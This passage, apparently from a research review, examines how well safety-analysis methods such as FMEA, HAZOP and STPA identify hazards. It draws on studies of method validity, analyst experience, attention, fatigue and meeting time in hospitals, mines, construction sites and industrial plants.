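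A diagram of steps can also leave out conditions inside the service that apply across many steps, such as a machine's accuracy or a patient's understanding of the treatment. The HFMEA group did raise patients' understanding, but "parked" it because it didn't fit the procedure. Its list kept only a narrower entry about making sure that the patient understands a new dose. In this case the hazard was lost because of the format, even though the group had thought of it.

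Scope doesn't explain every omission, however. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, even though one task in the diagram was to obtain a blood test result. The participants may have been thinking only about warfarin doses, or needles may have been too familiar to seem worth mentioning.

The participants did not notice that anything important was missing, and nine of the ten said their workshop had identified the most serious hazards in patient care. They should not be judged too harshly, because the earlier work had lasted much longer than an afternoon. The comparison was also informal, as two researchers made it without counting matches. But one of them had led the incident investigations, so they were well placed to notice when a familiar concern was absent.

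Potts and colleagues recommend "fuzzy boundaries", where the team records issues that fall outside the scope instead of rejecting them, and regularly reviews whether the scope should change. They also suggest analysing the functions a service has to fulfil, not just its steps. They did not try either idea in the study.

The score also depends on how researchers treat scope. Shebl and colleagues excluded incidents involving continuous infusions because the teams had agreed not to discuss such infusions. This is fair to the teams, but it means that leaving a hazard out of scope can never lower the score. Potts and colleagues made no such allowance, which is partly why their workshops look worse.

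### Analysts who don't know about the accident

Hindsight is less of a problem if the analysts aren't told about the accident. In 2013 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, published such a test of an emergency cooling system at a nuclear plant. In this system, a steam-driven turbine pumps water into the reactor, and a controller regulates the turbine by opening and closing a valve. *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018) describes a real event in which this system went wrong although no component had failed.

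The system already had an FMEA and a fault tree, which is a diagram that works back from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Thomas reports in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* that both had overlooked the causes of the event, and that only STPA found the actual scenario in the blind study. The STPA analysts had asked why the controller might open the valve further when the turbine was already running too fast, and they listed 14 possible causes. One was that the signal to start controlling arrives late because the switch that triggers it is set to respond too far into another valve's travel. An analysis that starts from broken parts has no obvious way to find such a cause.

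This is better evidence than a judgement made by someone who has already read the accident report, but it covers only one accident. Teams that use the same method often produce very different lists, so a single success could be due to the analysts instead of the method. Hindsight can also bias the final comparison, when someone who knows what happened decides whether an entry matches it. The validity formula also has no penalty for length, so a team could score 100% with a useless list of everything imaginable.

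Another of Thomas's examples is a machine that analyses gases in the blood. The existing FMEA listed 75 causes of accidents. A master's student using STPA found 175, including nine scenarios that led to a recall in the most serious American category. Thomas says the student's analysis also took less effort, but doesn't describe the comparison as blind. A list more than twice as long would probably contain more of the real causes even if its entries were no better chosen.

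In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios that those methods found and many more. That would be remarkable, since no team in the hospital or defence comparisons found everything that the other team did. Leveson and Thomas are the method's leading advocates, and several of Thomas's examples compared STPA with an existing fault tree, which the STPA analysts may have read beforehand. It seems reasonable to accept that STPA can find accidents in which nothing breaks, since it was designed to do so and the blind test supports this. The claim that it finds everything the older methods find still needs evidence from people who have no stake in STPA.

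### Hazards that the team found and nobody fixed

An accident does not prove that the analysts missed the hazard. They may have recorded it but underrated it, or managers may have neglected the remedy. Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, draws on investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board and argues that companies' continued misapplication of hazard analysis methods leaves hazards "undetected or unappreciated". Only the undetected hazards are failures of identification.

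The Board's investigation of a fatal explosion at a Williams chemical plant found both kinds of failure. The company had not effectively completed a key hazard analysis recommendation meant to protect the vessel that ruptured, the trade magazine ISHN reported. It had also done no hazard analysis of the operations its staff were carrying out that day. A researcher would count the earlier analysis as a success if the only test were whether it had named the danger, but as a failure if the only test were whether it had prevented the accident.

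Teams sometimes identify a hazard without following it through to its consequences. In 2025 the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) published a list of ten common misses in brainstorming-based safety analyses. The first is ending the analysis at overpressurisation, and the second is overlooking where a relief valve discharges. Someone comparing a worksheet with incident records would count "overpressure" as a match even if the team had never considered that the valve might release toxic gas beside a walkway.

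Accident investigations are a good source of such examples, but they can't show how often analyses fail, because investigators don't visit the plants where the analysis worked.

### What the records leave out

Most of what goes wrong in a hospital is never recorded in the incident database. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison with patients' notes in which a reporting system captured only about 6% of adverse events. In another study, staff reports captured 1% of prescribing errors. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk-assessment methods for patient safety*, a review by Heideveld-Chevalking, Calsbeek and colleagues (2019), includes a study of 211 operations in which observers recorded 65 departures from normal care per 100 cases, compared with seven from handwritten reports and one from the electronic system.

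If the missing reports were a random sample, they would only make the validity scores less precise, but some errors are easier to see than others. A missed dose can leave a blank on the patient's chart for the next nurse to find, while a badly chosen dose looks like any other entry. Omitted doses may therefore be overrepresented among the 22 incidents, which would make 59% too low. On the other hand, if hospital staff don't regard a practice as a mistake, they will neither report it nor mention it in an FMEA, so comparing the reports with the FMEA will not reveal it. That would make 59% too high, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

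Under-reporting also makes it harder to judge the teams' estimates of frequency. The teams expected most of the failures they identified to happen at least once a month, whereas staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Shebl and colleagues think this discrepancy casts doubt on the FMEA. But if the reporting system captures only a small share of incidents, the teams' estimates may have been more accurate than the database.

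Incident records also cover only what has already happened. The staff who reported the 13 matching incidents described all of them as causing minor harm or none. Three years of records from two hospitals would not normally include the rarest and worst events, which are a large part of the reason for doing a safety analysis. A team could do well in this comparison by listing everyday mishaps and still miss a failure that kills someone once in 20 years.

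Judging a safety analysis by the accidents that followed it can seriously underrate a good one, because engineers may have removed the hazards it identified. Suppose that a team finds 90 of a plant's 100 hazards and the engineers eliminate all 90. Every later accident will come from the other ten, and a researcher who compares those accidents with the team's list will report a validity of zero. Shebl and colleagues avoided this problem by using incidents from before the analysis meetings.

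Several of these researchers recommend that teams read the incident records before they start. Shebl and colleagues think that teams need sources beyond their own experience, and Suokas and Pyy wanted plants to collect operating experience systematically to supplement the analyses from the design stage. This is sensible advice, and the hospital teams would presumably have listed omitted doses if they had followed it. But once a team has read the records, researchers can no longer use them to test its foresight. Researchers who want a clean test therefore have to do what EPRI did and give an old system to analysts who have never heard of its accident.

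## Experience: studies that vary who does the analysis

Organisations tend to assume that experienced people find more hazards. On building sites, crews often go through the dangers of a job before they start it. An experienced worker typically leads the session because novices may not identify all the hazards, according to Din, Spitzmueller and Murari (2022) in *Using Virtual Technology for Job Hazard Analysis*. People similarly expect project managers to rely largely on experience when they identify risks, according to Maytorena, Winch and colleagues (2007) in *The Influence of Experience and Information Search Styles on Project Risk Identification*.

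Experience can mean at least three things here, and someone can have plenty of one and none of the others. In the case of the water heater:

- Experience of the technology: an engineer who has designed controllers knows that some of them overshoot after a late start.
- Experience of operating it: a caretaker knows that tenants complain about cold showers in January, and that somebody then sets the heater to 95.
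- Experience of the analysis method: someone who has led 50 STPA sessions knows that "too late" deserves more than a quick no.

*Safety by design* (Sacks, Whyte and colleagues, 2015) argues that building designers can make construction work safer, but they need to know about the hazards on site to do so. The researchers used virtual reality to get designers and builders to discuss the same design.

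Most studies compare people by job title or years of work, which mixes the three kinds together.

### A short list from the most experienced analyst

Caseley and colleagues describe Suokas's case in which the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards, but they don't say how many analysts took part, how long their lists were or what kind of experience the practitioner had.

One such case is weak evidence that experience makes analysts worse. If experience makes no difference, the most experienced of four analysts will have the shortest list a quarter of the time, and Suokas ran several comparisons, which makes one such result more likely. The expert may also have left out trivial entries, or hazards that existing safeguards already covered, so the shortest list could have been the best one. But the case does make it less likely that experience has a large and dependable effect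 on how many hazards a person finds.

Teams with similar experience can also produce different hazard lists. Both contractors in the defence project employed dedicated safety engineers who had worked on other developments. The Ministry's assessor judged both firms' principal engineers to be at least practitioner level, and both firms kept their key analysts throughout, but their hazard logs still differed considerably at the mid-point. The teams may have had different experience of the technology, since each knew its own firm's earlier products, but Caseley and colleagues did not measure that.

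### Finding hazards in pictures

The most direct comparisons of novices with experts come from mining and construction, where researchers show people pictures of a site and count the hazards they notice. Eiter, Bellanca and colleagues (2018), in *Recognizing Mine Site Hazards*, tested 49 volunteers at a US government laboratory. Each stood inside a ring-shaped screen ten metres across, looked at 32 panoramic pictures of a stone mine for up to two minutes each, and pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard. The pictures contained 101 hazards, such as an uncovered hole in the floor or a driver without a seatbelt. The researchers had staged 58 at the mine and used photo editing to create or enhance the rest.

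| Group | People | Average years in mining | Share of hazards they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety professionals | 12 | 20.3 | 61% |
| Experienced miners | 11 | 13.8 | 56% |
| New miners | 12 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Students on mining-related courses | 14 | 0.7 | 47% |

Scores rose with experience, but not by much. Thirteen more years of mining experience went with a score six percentage points higher, and only the difference between safety professionals and students was statistically significant. Judging by the published test statistics, the four groups account for about a fifth of the variation between people's scores, and small samples tend to exaggerate such figures. The best individual scored 78%, below the 90% that earlier researchers had treated as the mark of mastery.

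New and experienced miners differ mainly in operating experience. The safety professionals also had a job that consists largely of looking for hazards, which may matter more than years on site. Eiter and colleagues cite a similar result from *Hazard recognition and risk perception in construction* (Perlman, Sacks and Barak, 2014), in which safety directors outperformed both site superintendents and civil engineering students. The researchers had expected the superintendents to do best. Among the 61 people in that study, neither work experience nor hours of safety training had any apparent correlation with skill at identifying hazards. Practice at the task could explain the safety directors' advantage, but people who are good at noticing danger may also be more likely to take safety jobs. A comparison of existing groups can't show which explanation is right.

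The safety professionals in the mining study may also have had an advantage in the scoring, because former government inspectors and mine safety professionals helped decide what counted as a hazard. A mine inspector would probably agree with them that a blocked fire extinguisher belongs on the list, whereas a miner might see it and not think it worth pressing the button for. Some of the 14-point gap between professionals and students could therefore reflect a shared view of what an inspector should record.

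Solomon, Hasanzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Change Blindness on Worker Hazard Identification at Jobsites*, found an even smaller effect of experience in construction. Two versions of a photograph alternated on a screen until the viewer spotted the difference, such as a missing guardrail or a worker's missing safety line. Construction workers with an average of 14 years in the job spotted 75% of the changes that affected safety. Students with some work experience spotted 74%, and students with none spotted 70%. The gap between workers and complete novices is only about a quarter of a standard deviation and was not statistically significant. The workers also took about two seconds longer, but they were on average 16 years older than the students, so age may explain that.

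Scores in these studies depend heavily on what people are shown. Perlman and colleagues found that people identified more hazards on a virtual building site than in photographs and documents. Eiris, Gheisari and Esmaeili, in *Desktop-based safety training using 360-degree panorama and static virtual reality techniques*, also found higher scores in computer-generated scenes than in panoramic photographs. Students in an earlier pilot study described the computer-generated scenes as too clean and organised, which may be why hazards stand out in them. Eiris and colleagues also cite two earlier tests of a panorama platform. Users found 52% of the hazards in the test with only fall hazards and 30% in the test with several types. The two tests also had different participants, but the gap between their results is larger than the one between students and safety professionals at the mine.

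A more serious limitation is that a hazard in a picture already exists, and the viewer only has to notice it. A miner can see an uncovered hole in the floor and needs some knowledge of the rules to recognise it as a hazard. A team analysing a drawing of the same floor has to think of the possibility that an electrician will lift the cover to run a cable and forget to put it back. That takes imagination or a memory of similar events, so experience could plausibly matter more at the drawing stage than these studies suggest. Pictures also can't show many of the problems that HAZOP and STPA look for, such as a late signal or a controller that receives the wrong temperature.

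The same caution applies to research on training. Albert, Hallowell and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing Construction Hazard Recognition with High-Fidelity Augmented Virtuality*, were surprised that safety research had done so little to develop specialised strategies, given how many hazards go unrecognised. Eiter and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment in which some miners trained with close-up pictures of hazards and others with pictures of the same hazards in their usual surroundings. Miners who saw only the close-ups found fewer hazards afterwards. The content of training evidently affects how well it works, which may be one reason why we learn so little from counting training hours.

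### Beginners with a structured method

A structured method might make up for a lack of experience. *A Structured Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment Method for Automotive Systems* (Beckers, Holling and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea on eight master's students who had worked in the car industry for one to four years alongside their studies, mostly on software. They had experience of the technology, but most had never done a risk assessment to ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard. They analysed an electronic steering column lock, which stops thieves from driving a parked car and must not engage while the car is moving.

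Each student worked alone for 90 minutes with printed templates, four guide words ("no", "unintended", "early" and "late") and a list of driving situations. Beckers and colleagues then calculated each student's precision, the share of all fields filled in correctly, and productivity, the share filled in, correctly or not. A blank field therefore counts as an error in the precision score.

| Step | Precision | Productivity | Lowest and highest individual scores |
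|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 73% | 86% | 4 and 20 out of 20 |
| Driving situations | 72% | 97% | 7 and 17 out of 18 |
| Hazards | 84% | 97% | 2 and 8 out of 8 |
| Risk ratings | 84% | 100% | 3 and 8 out of 8 |
| Safety goals | 69% | 85% | 1 and 6 out of 6 |

The averages are respectable for beginners, but individual scores vary widely. The student who got only two of the eight hazard fields right had filled in every field in every step, so a manager checking the worksheet for blanks would have missed the errors. Another student was the worst of the eight students at listing faults but got all the hazard fields right.

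Afterwards the students discussed their results in two teams of four, and precision for hazards rose to 94%. Beckers and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but the teams had extra time and only had to agree on the single worst hazard. If the researchers marked each team on eight fields, 94% means 15 correct fields out of 16, and one more mistake would have lowered it to 88%. Seven of the eight students were satisfied with the final result and would have signed it, knowing it might end up in court.

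This study shows how closely beginners reproduce an expert analysis when the template supplies the guide words and situations. The answer key came from the researchers' own earlier analysis of the same lock with the same method, although a senior safety engineer checked answers that differed from it. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether beginners would think of a hazard that the experts had missed. The study also does not show how much experience helps, because it did not compare the beginners with more experienced analysts or break the scores down by years of work.

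Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, used only inexperienced analysts and varied the method. They divided 21 students at random into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once each, on a different system each time: a train door, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. The students had an hour's lecture on safety and two hours' training in each method. They rated their own experience in safety analysis on a five-point scale, with a median of 2 and no rating above 3.

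The task was to write safety requirements for the software, such as a rule that the doors must not open while the train is moving. On average, the students produced 44% of the requirements with STPA, 33% with FMEA and 23% with fault trees. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call these figures recall, but they add up to 100%, so they appear to be each method's share of all the requirements the students wrote, not the share of known requirements it found. STPA also covered the most types of requirement, at 70% against 60% and 30% for the other two methods. It took the longest, at 116 minutes against 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees. STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA in 23% more time, so the extra time might explain much of that lead.

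The experiment used students, who may be poor stand-ins for professionals. They were nearly new to all three methods, whereas an engineer who has drawn fault trees for 20 years might do much better with that method than with an unfamiliar one. The experiment could show which method suits beginners, but its results may not apply to a company that wants to retrain experienced analysts. It also included only nine analyses, so one strong group could noticeably shift the averages.

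*Experimental comparison of two safety analysis methods and its replication* (Jung, Höfig and colleagues, 2013) compared two kinds of fault tree, first with seven university staff working towards doctorates and then with eleven experts from industry. Neither kind led to significantly more correct solutions, but the participants rated the newer one, which follows the system's components, as clearer and easier to maintain. With 18 participants in total, the study was likely to detect only a large difference. Because it was designed to compare the two kinds of tree, it does not establish how much better the experts were at drawing them.

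### A team that had run the service and a team that had not

In haemodialysis, a machine cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Most dialysis patients in Singapore go to a centre for treatment, and a Singapore hospital wanted to start a programme for treating patients at home. *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis* (Haroon, Lau and colleagues, 2022) describes how the hospital ran an FMEA with the Royal Free Hospital in London, which had decades of experience with home treatment.

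The London team consisted of a kidney specialist, two nurse managers, two senior technologists and two patients who had each treated themselves at home for more than ten years. The Singapore team had three kidney specialists, a nurse manager and a newly trained home dialysis nurse. It also had someone who regularly ran FMEAs and a doctor from another institution with training in healthcare quality. Both teams knew dialysis well and had similar experience of the technology, but London had much more experience of running the service, and Singapore seems to have had more experience of FMEA.

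Each team listed the steps and analysed the failures separately, and then the teams merged their work in video meetings. Comparing the separate analyses would have been a nearly ideal way to find out what operating experience adds, but Haroon and colleagues published only the merged list of 59 possible failures. They did not mark which team suggested each one, so readers cannot count how many came from London alone.

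We can't tell from the entries who suggested them. They include a machine that doesn't fit in the patient's home, a drainage hole at the wrong height, supplies past their expiry date, and a relative who gets pricked by a needle. People who have installed these machines in flats would certainly think of such things, but a careful beginner with a floor plan might too.

Operating experience also shaped the analysis before anyone listed a failure, because the teams started their process map from London's established procedures and a literature search. The warfarin workshops showed that the map determines which steps a team asks about, so London's influence could be large even if few of the final entries came from its staff.

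Haroon and colleagues cite studies of established programmes, which found that serious incidents at home happened mostly to patients who had been doing the treatment for a while, with a median of two years. They suggest complacency, burnout and experimentation as possible reasons. A team that had never run such a service might have concentrated its safeguards on the first few weeks. The Singapore plan includes a thorough review of each patient every two years. But the finding about when incidents happen came from published studies, which the Singapore team could have read without a partner in London.

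The teams gave their highest FMEA scores to failures involving the patient's vascular access, where the needles enter the bloodstream. Vascular access is also the most common source of severe incidents in established home programmes. The match is reassuring, but it isn't an independent test, because the teams had read the literature on those incidents.

### Does experience narrow the search?

Experience plausibly limits what people look for as well as informing it. When asked what could go wrong, people first think of things that have gone wrong before. Experienced people can recall many of these, which can fill the time available or make the list look complete before anything unfamiliar comes up. They have also learnt which worries to dismiss. An operator may reject a hazard because it hasn't caused an accident in 20 years, but 20 years without an accident is poor evidence about one that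 happens once in 50 years.

If this is right, experts should outperform novices most on common hazards, and less or not at all on rare ones. Novices should also find some hazards that the experts miss.

The most recent supporting evidence comes from *A group-based hands-on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* (Okamoto, Nishioka and colleagues, 2026), in which 14 technologists and medical physicists who use a robotic radiotherapy machine listed failures for four types of treatment. The instructions explicitly asked for failures that had not happened yet, but the groups mainly listed common ones from routine practice. Okamoto and colleagues attribute this to limited time and the participants' direct clinical experience. But eight of the 13 who answered a questionnaire had never done a risk analysis before, so inexperience with the method could explain this equally well, and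 there was no group of novices to compare them with. The study measured success by how well participants thought they understood the method afterwards (11 of 13 said well), which doesn't show whether they had become better at finding hazards.

The participants did look beyond their own jobs. No doctors attended, yet the groups for brain and prostate treatment both gave their highest score to mistakes in outlining the radiation target, and both proposed that doctors check one another's work.

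The photograph experiment by Solomon and colleagues is weak further evidence that experience directs people's attention towards familiar dangers and away from everything else. Construction workers did better than complete novices at spotting changes that affected safety, but slightly worse (60% against 63%) on changes that didn't, such as a missing logo on a machine. However, the differences between groups were not significant, and missing a logo does no harm. Stronger evidence would be workers missing *hazards* that novices saw.

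The mining study doesn't support the argument. The type of hazard made a large difference to the scores, but Eiter and colleagues found no significant sign that experience helped more with some types than with others. This isn't a strong test, because several types had only one or two hazards. They suggest that people were best at spotting the hazards that cause the most accidents in the industry, which would fit the idea that familiarity guides the search. Their own accident figures don't support this. Hoisting was among the three types that people spotted most reliably, but it accounted for only 17 of more than 17,000 accidents.

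The results from the hospital teams that analysed two antibiotics fit the argument even less well. Both teams left out missed doses, although these were common in their own hospitals. If experience simply steered people towards common events, the teams would have listed them. Perhaps missed doses are so routine that staff no longer think of them as failures. Experience would then still do harm, but by making people overlook common events instead of rare ones.

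Experienced people also differ in how they look for information. In interviews with 45 construction practitioners about a simulated project, *Making sense of the future* (2018) identified three typical strategies for searching for risks. An average across experts may hide the difference between those who search narrowly and those who don't.

Total years of service probably matter less in choosing a team than whether it includes all three kinds of experience. This is partly a guess, because none of these studies put together teams with different mixes of experience and compared their lists. But long service gave only a small advantage wherever researchers measured it, and the antibiotic teams' lists differed partly according to their members' jobs.

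A better test of the narrowing argument would count the hazards that novices found and every expert missed. The mining experiment would be a good place to start because it recorded which of 101 hazards each person spotted. If twelve safety professionals each find 61% of the hazards and their misses are unrelated, the chance that all twelve overlook a particular hazard is about one in 80,000. If all twelve did overlook a hazard, they almost certainly missed it for a shared reason, and if several of the students had spotted it, that would be evidence that experience narrows the search.

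## Attentiveness: studies of attention, fatigue and time

An analyst can know about a hazard and still miss it if the knowledge doesn't come to mind at the right moment. The engineer in the water heater example may know that hot water rises and still read past the line about the thermometer. Most of the research on such lapses tested people who search images, such as radiologists and construction workers. A HAZOP team also searches a drawing, but it draws on its members' memories and imagination too, so the results apply only partly.

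### Looking straight at something and missing it

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, gave 24 radiologists the familiar task of finding lung nodules (small spots that can be cancerous) in CT scans. Each examined scans of five patients, with about ten nodules per scan. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan, 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five consecutive images. Twenty of the 24 did not report it. According to the review *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

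Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while attending to something else. The radiologists' eyesight was fine, but they were looking for small bright spots, and the gorilla was large and dark.

The gorilla is a poor stand-in for a hazard. It has no medical meaning, and nobody had asked the radiologists to report anything odd, whereas a safety team is asked to report whatever could go wrong. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most did not clearly show inattentional blindness. In several, the participants may have partly expected the object they missed, so the cause could be a different kind of lapse.

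Hults and colleagues also describe a study that better matches safety analysis, because the things people missed mattered to them. Neuroradiologists read MRI scans of 60 patients, all with known lesions. On a routine reading, they missed the lesions in 21 patients (a 65% detection rate). Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients (about 93%). Because every patient had a lesion, the comparison can't show how many false alarms the instruction would cause among healthy people.

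Guide words probably help a safety team in the same way. A row for "no flow" makes the team look for reasons why the flow might stop, and people are much more likely to find something they have been told to look for. If a hazard has no row, somebody has to notice it unprompted while the team is busy filling in the others. This is one possible explanation for why neither of the hospital teams that analysed antibiotics listed missed doses, and why the warfarin group "parked" its worry about patients' understanding.

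Searching for one specific problem can also make people miss others. Hults and colleagues report that when researchers asked 12 ophthalmologists to rule out melanoma, 11 missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal object. Radiologists who find one lesion may also stop looking and miss a second one in the same image. The equivalent in a HAZOP would be a team that records a blocked filter as the cause of "no flow" and moves on before anybody mentions the wrongly fitted valve.

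Even people who are searching for danger can overlook it. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Pammer and colleagues in which people saw photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether each was safe to drive on. One in ten failed to report a child running towards the road, and more than half missed an adult or child standing close beside it. The people standing still posed less immediate danger, but safety analysis deals largely with such cases, where nothing is wrong yet.

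### Choosing attentive people

Hults and colleagues give reasons to doubt that attentiveness is a single trait that an organisation could test for when choosing its safety teams. Conscientious airport baggage screeners miss fewer targets, and people who do well on vigilance tests are less likely to miss a second target after finding the first. But a meta-analysis of 74 samples found little sign that standard tests of cognitive ability predict who will notice something unexpected. Careful people may therefore do better on the questions in the worksheet without being better at noticing what it leaves out.

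Expertise has mixed effects on whether people notice unexpected objects. In the gorilla study, four of the 24 radiologists saw the gorilla, while none of the 25 people without medical training did, National Geographic reported. In a simulated traffic stop, 33% of experienced police officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. But in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023), professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a fingerprint. Robson and Tangen think part of the analysts' skill is filtering out whatever is irrelevant to the match.

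Expertise may help people notice unexpected things that are relevant to their job, such as a gun for a police officer, and make them less likely to notice irrelevant things, such as a gorilla for a fingerprint analyst. Safety teams can't always rely on this, because the hazards that surprise an industry are often ones its experts had considered irrelevant. Hults and colleagues suggest adding a review by people with different expectations or goals. This supports using a second source of candidate hazards, which would help more than telling the same team to concentrate harder.

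### Where construction workers look

Eye tracking comes closest to measuring attention during a search for hazards. The most detailed results come from a University of Nebraska group that showed 31 construction workers 35 photographs of real building sites for up to 20 seconds each. A headset recorded their gaze 500 times a second. The workers pressed a button to say whether they had found a hazard, then described what they had found.

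Hasanzadeh, Esmaeili and Dodd (2017), in *Impact of Construction Workers’ Hazard Identification Skills on Their Visual Attention*, divided the 21 workers with usable data into three equal groups by the share of hazards they had found (under 30%, 30–60% and over 60%). The group that found the most hazards looked at hazardous areas more often and returned to them more often, including fall-protection equipment, objects that could strike someone and untidy floors. It spent a smaller share of its time looking at ladders.

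One photograph in *Using Eye Movements to Identify Hazards Missed by At-Risk Workers*, a companion paper by Hasanzadeh, Esmaeili and colleagues (2017), illustrates the pattern. It shows two badly placed ladders and some clutter that someone could trip over.

| Area of the photograph | Share of viewing time, low scorers | Share of viewing time, high scorers | Returns to the area, low scorers | Returns to the area, high scorers |
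|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ladder | 26% | 13% | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Second ladder | 28% | 20% | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Clutter on the ground | 16% | 29% | 2.7 | 6.4 |

The low scorers spent more than half their time on the ladders. They also focused on immediate danger in other photographs, such as a worker near an open edge, and paid less attention to a badly installed guardrail or a misused safety line. This resembles the road experiment, in which people mostly saw the running child but not the one standing still.

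These results probably exaggerate the difference between the groups. Hasanzadeh and colleagues picked five of the 35 photographs for closer study because the groups' eye movements differed most on them. The study also can't show that looking more often makes people find more hazards, since a worker who already knows that clutter causes injuries will look back at it for that reason.

The high scorers may also have looked for longer. In a photograph of two workers on an aerial lift, both groups spent about 40% of their viewing time on one of the hazardous areas, but the high scorers' eyes came to rest there 25 times on average and the low scorers' 15 times. The ratio was similar for the first photograph. Unless the high scorers' glances were much shorter, they must have studied the whole photograph for longer before pressing the button. If so, part of the apparent skill is persistence, which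 is easier to teach.

A third paper on the experiment by Hasanzadeh, Esmaeili and Dodd, *Measuring the Impacts of Safety Knowledge on Construction Workers’ Attentional Allocation* (2017), compared workers by experience. Those with more than ten years in the industry looked back at each hazardous area 2.2 times on average, compared with 1.8 times for those with less than five years, but they did not first look at the areas any sooner. A standard ten-hour safety course made almost no difference to where people looked. The samples were small, with only 20 people in the comparison by experience, and the results show where people looked, not whether they identified the hazards.

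### Long sessions and tired analysts

Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for rare events over a long period. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half-hour. Psychologists have since found similar declines in many monotonous tasks.

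A safety analysis is also repetitive, since the team asks the same few questions about every part of the system and most of the answers reveal no hazard. But unlike people watching a dial, team members talk, disagree and take turns, which may keep them alert for much longer than half an hour. Attention very likely declines during a long HAZOP, but the laboratory studies don't establish when a facilitator should stop.

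The usual advice is to limit a HAZOP team to a few hours a day, but organisations don't follow it consistently. Only some of the offshore companies that Rushton and colleagues surveyed limited session length, and the eight-day offshore workshop that Turner described averaged more than seven hours a day.

In the later analysis of how workshops go wrong, Turner says that sessions that run too long without breaks cause fatigue, which lowers the quality of the output. Turner adds that the team may miss hazards if the facilitator fails to hold people's attention. This is informed opinion, since Turner measured neither fatigue nor hazards. Reviews of image-based work also link fatigue to poorer performance. *A Systematic Review of Eye-Tracking Studies of Construction Safety* lists it among the personal factors that affect how well workers recognise hazards. *Why we still miss breast cancers* attributes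 some of the tumours that radiologists miss to fatigue, time pressure and phone messages, and recommends short breaks and a second reader.

The warfarin study allows a rough check, because Potts and colleagues published the number of risks that each group listed for each of the seven tasks, in the order of the diagram:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Task 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
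| SWIFT group (2 hours) | 16 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| HFMEA group (6 hours) | 8 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 5 | 8 | 12 |

The number of risks the HFMEA group listed did not fall towards the end of its six hours, which suggests that tiredness did not greatly reduce its output. The dip at task 5 probably reflects the task, as the SWIFT group also found only five risks there. The SWIFT group may have rushed its last task, for which it listed five risks, although it had listed ten for the task before. However, these are only two groups, the tasks differ in size, and a tired team might list as many risks as before but more obvious ones.

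Attention can narrow for reasons other than tiredness. Paul Baybutt, a process safety consultant, has argued that cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in thinking, can distort the work of hazard analysis teams in the process industries. With availability bias, for example, people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can remember a case of it. With confirmation bias, they look for evidence that supports what they already believe, so a team that thinks a design is safe may look mainly for safeguards.

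Safety analysts almost certainly have these biases, since everybody does, but it is hard to show that a bias caused a particular omission. Availability bias would explain why a team listed common errors and left out rare ones. The antibiotic teams left out a common error, but someone could attribute that to a different bias. If biases can explain either result, they can't help a facilitator predict what the next team will miss.

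Researchers seem very rarely to have measured analysts' attention during a real safety analysis and compared it with the hazards the analysts found. The closest studies took place in laboratories and used photographs and scans. *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries*, a review, found studies of hazard identification only in construction. Eye tracking might not help much in a meeting, because someone can look at a drawing while thinking about something else.

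A simpler study could use existing software to record the time of each worksheet entry while two teams work through the same drawings in opposite orders. If both teams found fewer hazards in the drawings they reached late in the day, fatigue or hurry would be the likely cause, and the results would show roughly when it set in.

### Too little time

Analysts in the warfarin workshops run by Potts and colleagues complained more about lack of time than about long sessions. When asked about the workshops' main limitations, four of the five people in the two-hour session named lack of time, as did all five in the six-hour session. One person in the six-hour session also complained that it was long.

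Wanting more time doesn't prove that more time would have revealed more hazards. The best evidence that it might have done so comes from the older Danish project, where the HAZOP with more meeting time found more disturbances, though that HAZOP also benefited from a checklist and earlier practice.

Teams spend much of a session on work other than looking for hazards. The table below shows how many hazards or failures teams listed per hour of meeting.

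| Analysis | Hours | Hazards or failures | Per hour | Other work in the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potts and colleagues, SWIFT | 2 | 61 | 31 | Choosing the three most important |
| Potts and colleagues, HFMEA | 5.5 | 72 | 13 | Scoring each one and deciding which to study further |
| Shebl, each team | 6 | 50 | 8 | Drawing the process, finding causes, scoring, proposing remedies |
| Finnish children's department, eight teams together | 24 | 59 | 2.5 | Describing the process, finding causes, scoring, planning remedies |

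The systems differ in size, so the rates can't be used to rank the teams. But the rate drops as the teams take on more tasks, and if a manager doubles the length of a workshop, the extra time may go mostly to scoring. Turner recommends deciding deliberately how "pure" a study should be. A team can score each hazard as it goes, or it can leave the scoring to the end of a section, a day or the whole study, so that it can first give its full attention to finding hazards. Nobody appears to have tested which order finds more hazards.

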